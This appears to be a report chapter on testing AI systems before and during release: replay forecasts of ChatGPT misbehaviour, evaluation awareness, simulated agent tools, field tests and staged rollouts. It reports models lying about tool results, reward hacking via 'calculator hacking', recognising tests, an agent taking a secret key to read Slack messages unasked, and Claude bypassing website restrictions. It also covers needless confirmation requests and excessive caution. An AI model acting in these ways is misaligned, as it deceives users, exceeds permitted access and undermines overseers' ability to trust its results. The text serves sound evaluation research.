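If the graders changed between steps 4 and 5, nobody could tell whether a different rate came from the model or from the grading. The last step also makes it possible to prove the forecast wrong, which is rare among safety tests. OpenAI's usual test, Challenging Prompts, consists of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4 gave a disallowed answer to 21.0% of the challenging prompts about harassment, but in only about 0.063% of its live replies.

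The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4 it forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine were misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not hold for those.

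Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before they first looked at the outcomes. The published GPT-5.4 forecasts were therefore blind, but OpenAI did not have them when it decided to release the model. The March forecasts did not beat the challenging prompts by a statistically significant margin.

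### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation did best at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. In 13 cases, the rate of some disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, and the challenging prompts did so in seven. Only four of the 13 cases involve GPT-5.4. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concern extremist content, where neither the old nor the new model failed on any prompt, so the test predicted no change rather than a change in the wrong direction.

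Forecasting the rates themselves is harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
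| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across 60 forecasts for three models, forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets this broad order right will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

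Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this assumption of no change. It did in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. Many rates had barely changed, and the simulation's own errors are larger than a small change. The simulation was more accurate than the assumption in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine where it changed less.

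Before a release, however, a developer has only the forecasts and doesn't know which rates will actually change. In five categories, the forecast rate for GPT-5.4 was at least twice or at most half the rate measured for GPT-5.2, and in three of them the real rate moved in the forecast direction. The simulation forecast that the rate of invented facts would halve, but it rose.

Comparing a simulation of the old model with one of the new is safer, because an error that affects both equally cancels out. OpenAI did this in the system card, or safety report, for GPT-5.6 Sol. It forecast, for example, that the model would falsely claim to have finished work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. The company counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. If nothing had changed in 20 categories, about two would still meet that threshold.

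The same card shows how easily a developer can lose the ability to carry out the fifth step. OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation since making them. Developers who improve their method should keep the old version running until they have checked the forecasts they made with it.

### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser but acts as though it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which earns a high score without doing what the developers wanted. It appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found that their audit would have caught it before that release. They know of no other new misbehaviour in the ChatGPT conversations from these releases, so the audit's only known success is retrospective and involves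 a fairly common behaviour.

The simulation forecast that calculator hacking would fall by about 85% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It more than tripled instead, reaching 21 times the forecast rate. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on the openings of its own live conversations as well as those of older GPT-5.2 conversations. If GPT-5.4 misbehaves at different rates in live use and in replays of its own conversations, the simulated environment must differ from the real one. If its rate differs between replays of the two sets of openings, the cause is a change in what users ask.

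The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that their software for generating replies differed from the live service's, a mismatch they have since corrected.

A developer can check the environment before release by replaying the current model's conversations. When OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.5, and several errors were too large to be due to chance. OpenAI's simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced no calculator hacking. After the miss with GPT-5.4, that result is reassuring only if the simulation can reproduce the behaviour at the rate seen in a model known to do it.

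Users' requests also change from week to week. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also changing its system prompts during those months. Williams and colleagues sampled openings from a long period, and now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness makes test results too optimistic if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. According to OpenAI, this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural tests.

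Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation as real use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for any thought about how it would be graded or monitored, which they call metagaming.

| Sign of awareness | Traditional tests | Simulated conversations | Real conversations |
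|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy labels the conversation a test | 98.9–100% | 5.12% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.007% | 0.018% |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.076% | 0.12% |

Traditional tests were recognizable largely by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations that the detector mislabelled came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

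These figures show that replayed conversations look like real ones, at least to GPT-5.2. They don't measure how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. The detector was answering a direct question, and a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. A model may also recognise a test without writing that down.

The comparison was also an easy test of replay, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. Before a real release, the new model reads earlier replies that a different model wrote, and the change of style might help it recognize the test. Testers should therefore measure test awareness again with each new model.

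### Simulated tools for agents

Replay is harder for agents, because their next step depends on files, databases and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased agent on the live versions could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead uses another language model to simulate the tools. If the agent tries to delete a file, the simulator returns the response the real computer would have given.

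Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex, its programming agent. They gave the simulator four aids:

- the original session, so that an identical command gets an identical answer, including any temporary network fault
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which the simulator can run commands
- a database of past tool calls and the replies to them
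- access to network services that allows reading but not writing.

They measured realism much as Kissane and colleagues did for audits, by having a judge model try to tell a real continuation from a simulated one. The judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the judge and the simulator were both GPT-5.4, so the judge may have missed mistakes that a programmer would notice. A plausible reply can also be wrong. If the simulator reports that a backup succeeded when the real one would have failed, the testers never see how the agent handles the failure.

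The original session also helps less when the new agent acts differently from the old one. A shop replaying old claims through its refund agent would run into this problem as soon as the new version looked up an order that the old version hadn't. The shop could keep a dated copy of its order records for the simulator to consult, and send every payment to a dummy account.

OpenAI has since used simulated tools in release decisions. The simulation for GPT-5.6 Sol forecast more severe misbehaviour than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use of the new model. For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal programming tasks. Monitors flagged 34 of Astra's runs, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, for actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one flagged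 run, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Without asking, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

The models' reasoning showed more awareness of being tested in the Astra simulation than in the ChatGPT replay. Astra's showed it in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had shown this awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags. That check misses tasks on which a model was aware of the test but kept this out of its written reasoning, and the same card reports that Astra has more control over that reasoning than Sol does.

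### Replay with public conversations

Outside testers can't see a company's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public set of one million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast off by a factor of 2.44 would be about 24 or 4. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the public data correctly predicted which would do better, compared with 50% for guessing.

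WildChat is out of date, which makes it a poor guide to some kinds of failure. About two-thirds of its conversations have only one or two user messages, and few resemble work with an agent. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that prediction errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most connected with agents, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. A tester could reasonably use WildChat to compare how often two chatbots produce hateful text, but not to forecast whether an agent will claim to have run a check that it skipped.

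Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning, which may be the only evidence that a false statement was deliberate. In Williams and colleagues' study, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

A public data set does allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat messages, and asked GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned replies. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, the two rankings almost matched, even though Petri's scenarios are designed to provoke serious misconduct and 3% of the WildChat messages were only greetings. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may largely be measuring ordinary faults, such as overconfidence. They also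 warn that a judge from OpenAI might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

### Shadow mode in driving and medicine

Unlike recordings, shadow mode can show whether a system copes with today's data, such as images from a camera that has slipped out of position or a laboratory result that arrives late. In a car, a person or the approved software drives while the new software receives the same sensor data and calculates what it would do. A recorder saves the moments when the two disagree, for example when the new software would have braked and the driver didn't, and reviewers decide which was right. They should also review a random sample of the moments when the two agreed, because both may have missed the same cyclist.

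Shadow mode tests decisions one at a time. Suppose the new software always steers slightly too far to the right. While a person keeps the car in the middle of the lane, each of the software's decisions looks almost correct. If the software were in control, the errors would add up and the car would leave the lane. If the software would have changed lanes, the recording can't show what would have happened next, because the cameras recorded the view from the original lane. Engineers can continue the scene in a simulator, but the result depends on how well the simulator predicts what the other drivers would do.

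A hospital can run a model on current patients and hide its output from the staff who treat them. In an invented example, a model monitors 1,000 patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sepsis develops in 50 of them, and the model raises an alert for 120 patients, including 40 of those 50. It detects 80% of cases, and one alert in three is correct. But doctors had begun treating 25 of the 40 before the alert, so its alerts could have given them new information about only 15 of the 50 patients. A test on old records might not reveal this if it used laboratory results that weren't yet available when the doctors made their decisions.

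Treatment can also distort the count. If the model correctly warns of an infection that doctors happen to treat early, the patient may never develop sepsis. Reviewers who know only the final diagnosis will then mark the alert as a false alarm, so they need to read the notes from the time of the alert.

The hospital must also decide in advance what to do if someone monitoring the test sees an alert for a patient in danger whom the staff have overlooked. Ignoring the alert would protect the data but leave the patient at risk, so the obvious rule is to tell the staff, record the intervention and analyse that patient separately.

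For an agent, shadow mode also needs simulated tools. The shop could let a new refund agent read each claim while a clerk decides it, but the agent must not be able to pay. If its payment request fails, the agent may look for another way to pay, which it wouldn't have done in real use. The simulator should therefore return a realistic confirmation, and the shop should record the attempted payment.

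### What replay and shadow mode both miss

Very rare failures seldom appear in replayed conversations. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that its experiments can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling, with extra replays of risky openings. Red teaming is still needed to find out which openings are risky.

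Replayed inputs also miss new kinds of use, because they come from people using the old system. If the shop's new agent can arrange exchanges as well as refunds, last month's conversations will contain few requests for an exchange. Shadow mode doesn't help, since today's customers don't know about the new service either. Williams and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence that the method can handle a sudden change in what a model can do.

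Finally, neither method shows how users react to the new system. Replay stops after one reply, and in shadow mode people respond to the old system or to a clerk. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating further turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. But their graders looked only at the last reply, and some harm builds up over a long conversation. OpenAI tests for such harm separately, using simulated users who respond to the model. In deliberately difficult test conversations about self-harm, 85.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with the company's policy, compared with 97.7% for GPT-5.4.

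But the medical chatbot study found that simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones. To learn what people do with the answers, testers have to let them use the new version in a field test.

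## Field tests and staged release

In a field test, people use a system for its ordinary purpose in real or realistic surroundings. This exposes them to the system's mistakes, so testers have to plan how to limit harm as well as how to measure failures.

### Designing a field test

Suppose the shop wants to try its refund agent on real claims for a month. Its own staff would be poor test users because they know the refund policy, and volunteers may be unusually fond of new technology. A random sample of the customers who file claims avoids both problems. If customers can decline, the shop should record how many do and what kinds of claims they have. Participants should also bring their own goals, because people acting out a scenario, as in the medical chatbot study, may describe it differently from people with a real problem.

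The shop also needs a comparison group, whose claims go to clerks as before. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, even in ways that nobody measured. The shop should assign customers rather than single claims, because otherwise a customer refused by the agent could file again and reach a clerk. Similarly, researchers who test AI tools for doctors often assign doctors rather than patients, because a doctor might use what they learned from the tool to treat patients in the comparison group.

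Assigning doctors has a cost, because one doctor's patients tend to have similar results. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per doctor, and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between doctors. With 50 patients per doctor and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 3.45. A study of 5,000 patients then provides about as much information as one of 1,450 independent patients.

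Before the test starts, the shop should choose a main outcome, such as the share of claims that end with the wrong payment, and a few secondary ones, such as complaints. Otherwise it could pick whichever outcome made the agent look best. It should also analyse customers by the group it assigned them to, even if they switch (intention-to-treat analysis). If 200 of the 1,000 customers assigned to the agent abandon it and phone a clerk, leaving them out would remove the people the agent served worst.

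Logs can show that a user ignored a warning, but an observer may see that the warning appeared after the customer had left. Observers should not help, and they should watch only some sessions, because people behave differently when watched.

Finally, the shop needs rules for stopping the test and someone with the authority to apply them. It might stop the test at once if the agent pays more than its limit, and pause it if at least four of the first 100 decisions are wrong. If clerks get 1% of claims wrong, the second rule would pause an agent with the same error rate only about 2% of the time, but would pause one with an 8% error rate about 96% of the time.

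### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST tried field testing alongside two cheaper methods in a pilot of its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report that five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications were chatbots, and each attempted one or more of three tasks:

- TV Spoilers: discuss a television series without giving away the plot. Spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information.
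- Meal Planner: suggest food that fits the user's diet and preferences. This stood in for risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias.
- Pathfinder: give accurate travel advice. This stood in for the risk that a model confidently states something false.

In NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing checks claimed capabilities with fixed prompts, red teaming stress-tests the application, and field testing examines how people use it. Model testing had three prompts for television, five for travel and eight for meals, and all eight meal prompts belonged to one conversation about hamburgers and hot dogs for 4 July. Field testers instead asked about their own programmes, trips and diets, for as long as they liked.

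Each task had rules about what the application must withhold and what it must provide, so excessive caution also counted as a violation. Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations of 508 dialogues, and the human testers completed questionnaires. Annotators answered the question about rule violations 741 times. They found a violation in 185 cases and none in 445, and could not decide in the other 111 (15%). These figures combine attacks with ordinary use, so they don't give a failure rate for either.

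NIST combined the judgements in a measurement tree, which merges many detailed scores into a few broader ones. *Branching Out* (2025) presents the method. NIST (2025) published these example scores, on a scale where 10 is the greatest risk:

| Test | Application A, Pathfinder | Application B, TV Spoilers | Application C, Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
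| Field test | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Application A looked almost faultless on the fixed prompts, but its score, where higher is worse, was more than three times as high in the field. Application C did much worse on the fixed prompts than with ordinary users. Its fixed prompts kept adding restrictions to the same meal, including a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a request for meat "the more raw, the better". Ordinary users may have made easier requests. In each column the overall score equals the highest of the other three, so Application C's overall score is its score on the fixed prompts.

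Part of the gap between methods comes from the scoring. The fixed-prompt score averages five of the annotators' judgements, whereas the field score also includes other judgements and the users' questionnaires. The pattern still holds when the field score averages only the five judgements that both tests share, which gives 2.13, 2.88 and 2.84 for A, B and C.

The questionnaires provided information that the annotators' labels alone would not have. Field testers gave Application B a risk score of zero for revealing spoilers, but 5.00 for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying. It may have avoided spoilers by telling users very little.

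As NIST warns, scores for different applications cannot be compared, because each column covers a different application doing a different task. Application C's 6.30 might reflect a worse product, a harder task or harsher prompts. To find out which product is better, testers would have to give several applications the same task, the same prompts and similar users. The published examples include only one application per task.

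The pilot had other limits. After the testing, NIST decided which questions counted towards the scores, and it is still working on how to calculate the scores' uncertainty. Its field test used testers NIST had recruited, in what it calls "pseudo-real world conditions". NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that ARIA is not designed for operational testing or certification. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations.

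### The Penda Health study

A study in Kenya tested an AI tool in ordinary medical work. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during a visit, but the clinician makes every decision. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one offers advice, and the clinician must read a red alert before continuing.

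*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Splitting each clinic mattered because the clinics serve different populations. The analysis covered 20,589 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 18,990 visits to 49 without it. For the comparison group, the tool ran in shadow mode, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have seen.

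A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They did not know which clinicians had the tool, or even that the study concerned AI. Clinicians with AI Consult made fewer errors of every kind:

| Kind of error | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
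| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

The table also implies how common errors were. Avoiding one treatment error in every 13.9 visits lowers the error rate by about 7.2 percentage points. If that is a 13% reduction, the raters found treatment errors in roughly 55% of the comparison group's visits, and most errors still occurred with the tool.

The tool's effect on patients' recovery is less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of the tool group's patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The raters saw only written records, and AI Consult flags gaps in those records, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The large drop in history-taking errors fits that explanation. But clinicians without the tool may have learned from colleagues who had it, which would make the tool's effect look smaller than it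 was.

OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, which makes it particularly important that the physicians who rated visits were blinded. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings, so a developer who relied on the model's ratings would have overstated the benefit.

### What Penda changed after early use

An earlier version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. Penda's reviewers found no unsafe advice in an audit of 100 cases, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct suggestions. Penda rebuilt it to run automatically whenever a clinician finished an important part of the record.

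The first month of the 2025 trial was an induction period, during which Penda kept changing the tool. Clinicians reported that it recommended tests their clinics didn't offer, so the developers adjusted its instructions. Observers at every clinic found that responses became too slow to be useful when many clinicians used the system at once, a problem that earlier testing had missed. Engineers rewrote the code and brought the average response time below three seconds.

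Penda also tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. In the first month, this share was only slightly lower for clinicians with the tool than for those whose alerts were hidden. Most of the red alerts were sound, so the problem was largely how people used them. Some clinicians, for example, wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine. From March, Penda coached clinicians to write notes during the visit, appointed an experienced user in each clinic to help colleagues, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers, and the tool's effect then grew.

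The results therefore apply to the tool and the coaching together. A clinic that installed the same software without coaching might see little benefit, as Penda did at first.

### Widening access in stages

Even a large field test may miss rare failures. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and sets conditions for continuing, stopping or going back. Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations a day, and a new version fails seriously in one of every 10,000. Releasing it to everyone would cause about 100 serious failures a day. Releasing it to 1% of users would cause about one a day, with a 95% chance of at least one within three days. The developer would probably learn of the problem in that time, after about three failures instead of the 300 that a full release would cause over the same three days.

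Staged release works only if someone notices the failures. If customers usually take two weeks to complain about a wrongful refusal, a three-day stage will end before most complaints arrive.

The developer should choose the 1% at random, keep each person on the same version, and compare them with everyone else over the same days. If it compared them with last month's users instead, it could confuse a change in the system with a change in what people ask. Developers of the most advanced models sometimes start with chosen organisations rather than a random group. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions that both OpenAI and Anthropic have released models to selected partners first. Partners can report faults in detail, but they may use a model very differently from the public.

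A driverless taxi service can widen its operating conditions as well as its group of passengers. An illustrative plan might look like this:

| Stage | People in the car | Conditions | Reason to stop or go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety driver | A few districts, dry days | Driver has to prevent a collision |
| 2 | Staff as passengers, no driver | Same as stage 1 | Car blocks traffic or needs rescue too often |
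| 3 | Invited members of the public | Same as stage 1 | Passengers leave the car in unsafe places |
| 4 | Invited members of the public | Night and light rain added | Hard braking rises above the agreed rate |
| 5 | Anyone | More districts and faster roads added, one at a time | Any earlier reason, in the new conditions |

Stage 2 uses the same roads but is a large step, because nobody in the car can correct its mistakes any more. Before starting it, the company should go back to each time the safety driver took over and use a simulator to work out what would have happened otherwise. It should also avoid changing two things at once. If it admitted the public and began night driving in the same week, it would struggle to explain a rise in hard braking.

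### Rollback

Rollback means returning to an earlier version or a narrower set of conditions. Anthropic did this when it removed the line that had made Claude Code's answers worse. Rollback is quick only if the developer has kept the old model, instructions, tools and documents in working order and has practised switching back. The new version may also have written records that the old one can't read.

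The developer should decide in advance which results will trigger a rollback, and let the person on duty order one without waiting for a meeting. After a rollback, someone should check that the failure rate returns to its previous level. If it doesn't, the cause is probably something other than the new release, such as a tool or what users are asking.

Rolling back a release doesn't undo what the system has already done. The shop can restore last week's agent in minutes, but it still has to find the customers whose claims the new one wrongly refused. A taxi company can't switch off its software while its cars are in traffic, so the cars need a safe way to end their trips. The harder an action is to reverse, the smaller the early stages should be, and the stronger the case for having a person approve each action.

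### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has used such stages for medical prescriptions. In October 2026 it approved an AI system from Nolla Health that issues first prescriptions for acne, as Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports. The system treats only adults, excludes severe acne and oral medicines, and chooses from treatments approved in advance. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

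| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them |
| 3 | Later patients | Reviews a weekly sample |

The pilot ends on 5 October 2027. Its narrow scope makes later review more reasonable, because using the wrong cream for a day will usually do little harm. The same schedule would be reckless for a drug that can kill in one dose.

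Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At a 4% disagreement rate, the system would issue about 20 prescriptions in stage 2 that a clinician would have changed. Some disagreements are only matters of preference, so reviewers need to grade how serious each one is.

The first stage is too small to reliably reveal rare harm. An error that affects one patient in 200 has a 61% chance of not appearing among 100 patients. Reaching 100 patients is also a weak condition for moving to the next stage, since the physician might have corrected ten of the first 100 prescriptions. A better condition would also limit the number of serious corrections.

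An earlier Utah pilot shows that early evidence can be hard to interpret. Doctronic's system has been handling prescription renewals there since January 2026. Physicians were to review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. TechTarget reports that in the first results, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a physician. Reviewers agreed with most of its recommendations.

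However, the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state has since begun an independent review. Reviewers who see the system's recommendation first may also tend to accept it. A fairer test would have some physicians decide the same cases without seeing the recommendation.

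Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board raised concerns about the Doctronic pilot in April. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that a physician was still reviewing every renewal in the first phase. This review protects patients in that phase, but it doesn't establish whether the system is safe without it.

### When the test does harm

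Patients in a field test can usually agree to take part, but an agent with internet access can affect people who don't know that a test exists. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude got around restrictions on real websites or submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and judged that the cases had minimal effect.

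The company considered these cases much less severe than cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier in the year. In the earlier incidents, testers had deliberately run models without their normal cyber safeguards, according to Axios. In one of those incidents, an outside organisation had misconfigured the test environment, so the model could reach the internet. Turning off safeguards to measure what a model can do therefore makes a secure test environment more important.

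Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded to the website cases by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic. Testers can recover some realism by building their own working sites, or by asking a site's owner for permission and limiting the agent to a list of allowed actions.

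Telling an agent to stay within the test is not enough, because the test may be meant to find failures to follow instructions. Before each test, someone should try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a further safeguard, a program that monitors for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also searched records of recent tests and found that models had used several configuration mistakes but had not compromised any outside system.

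If an agent affects an outsider, the testers should stop the test, tell the person or organisation affected and keep the full log. They should count the event as a failure of the agent, even if a mistake in the test set-up made it possible, and record that mistake separately.

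## How much testing a claim about failure rates needs

After counting the failures in a test, testers have to work out what failure rate the count supports. Even a test with no failures can be weak evidence that a system is reliable. A system that fails once in every 50 uses on average has a 13% chance of getting through 100 trials without a failure.

### The zero-failure test

Suppose the shop wants to show that its refund agent pays the wrong amount on fewer than one claim in 10,000. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance that all of n trials succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The shop chooses n so that an agent exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

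(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.0001, the agent must handle 29,956 claims without a failure. For small p, the formula gives about 3/p trials, so n trials without a failure support the conclusion that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For example, a perfect record with the first 100 patients in Nolla Health's pilot would support only an upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate.

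Passing this kind of test at 95% confidence does not mean that an agent has a 95% probability of meeting the limit. Suppose the shop tests 100 agents, of which ten never fail and 90 fail once in 10,000 claims. All ten perfect agents will pass, along with four or five of the others. Nearly a third of the agents that pass will therefore be no better than the limit.

The formula also assumes that graders notice every failure. If they miss one in ten, the shop needs about 33,300 claims. Checking is often the largest part of the work. At five minutes a claim, even 29,956 claims would take one person about 2,500 hours.

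### Allowing for some failures

A good agent can easily fail this test. One that errs once in 20,000 claims, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of handling 29,956 claims without an error. The shop can give it a better chance by planning a longer test that tolerates a few failures:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Chance that an agent with half that rate passes |
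|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 22% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 31% |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 39% |
| 5 | about 105,100 | 57% |
| 10 | about 169,600 | 77% |

The shop has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it plans for no failures, sees one and then extends the test to 47,400 claims, an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit gets a second chance to pass. This raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%, and each further extension would raise it more.

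### The mileage a driverless car needs

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They treated each mile as a trial. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles when the report was published.

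A fleet that is only slightly safer than human drivers needs far more driving to show it. If its true death rate were 20% lower than theirs, it would need about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of showing a statistically significant difference, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. The hundred cars would take about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles.

Testing claims about less severe events takes much less driving because those events happen more often. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so the zero-failure test takes 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes. Testers can also lower the confidence level, and Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for components. At 50% confidence, about 64 million miles without a death would be enough, but a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass half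 the time.

The benchmark US rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At those rates, the required test distance is 214 million to 272 million miles.

### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Waymo's *Safety Impact* page reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, almost exactly RAND's figure. That doesn't complete RAND's test, which allows no deaths at all and uses a benchmark for the whole country, freeways included. Waymo considers its mileage still too small for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes alone. For more common outcomes, its published rates and differences imply these approximate counts:

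| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |

The crash rates for human drivers are estimates. Waymo starts with police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, since crash rates differ within a city. For injury crashes, it also adjusts for the 32% that people never report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

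The 95% reduction is based on only three Waymo crashes. If the estimate of 58 crashes for human drivers is right, a 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%.

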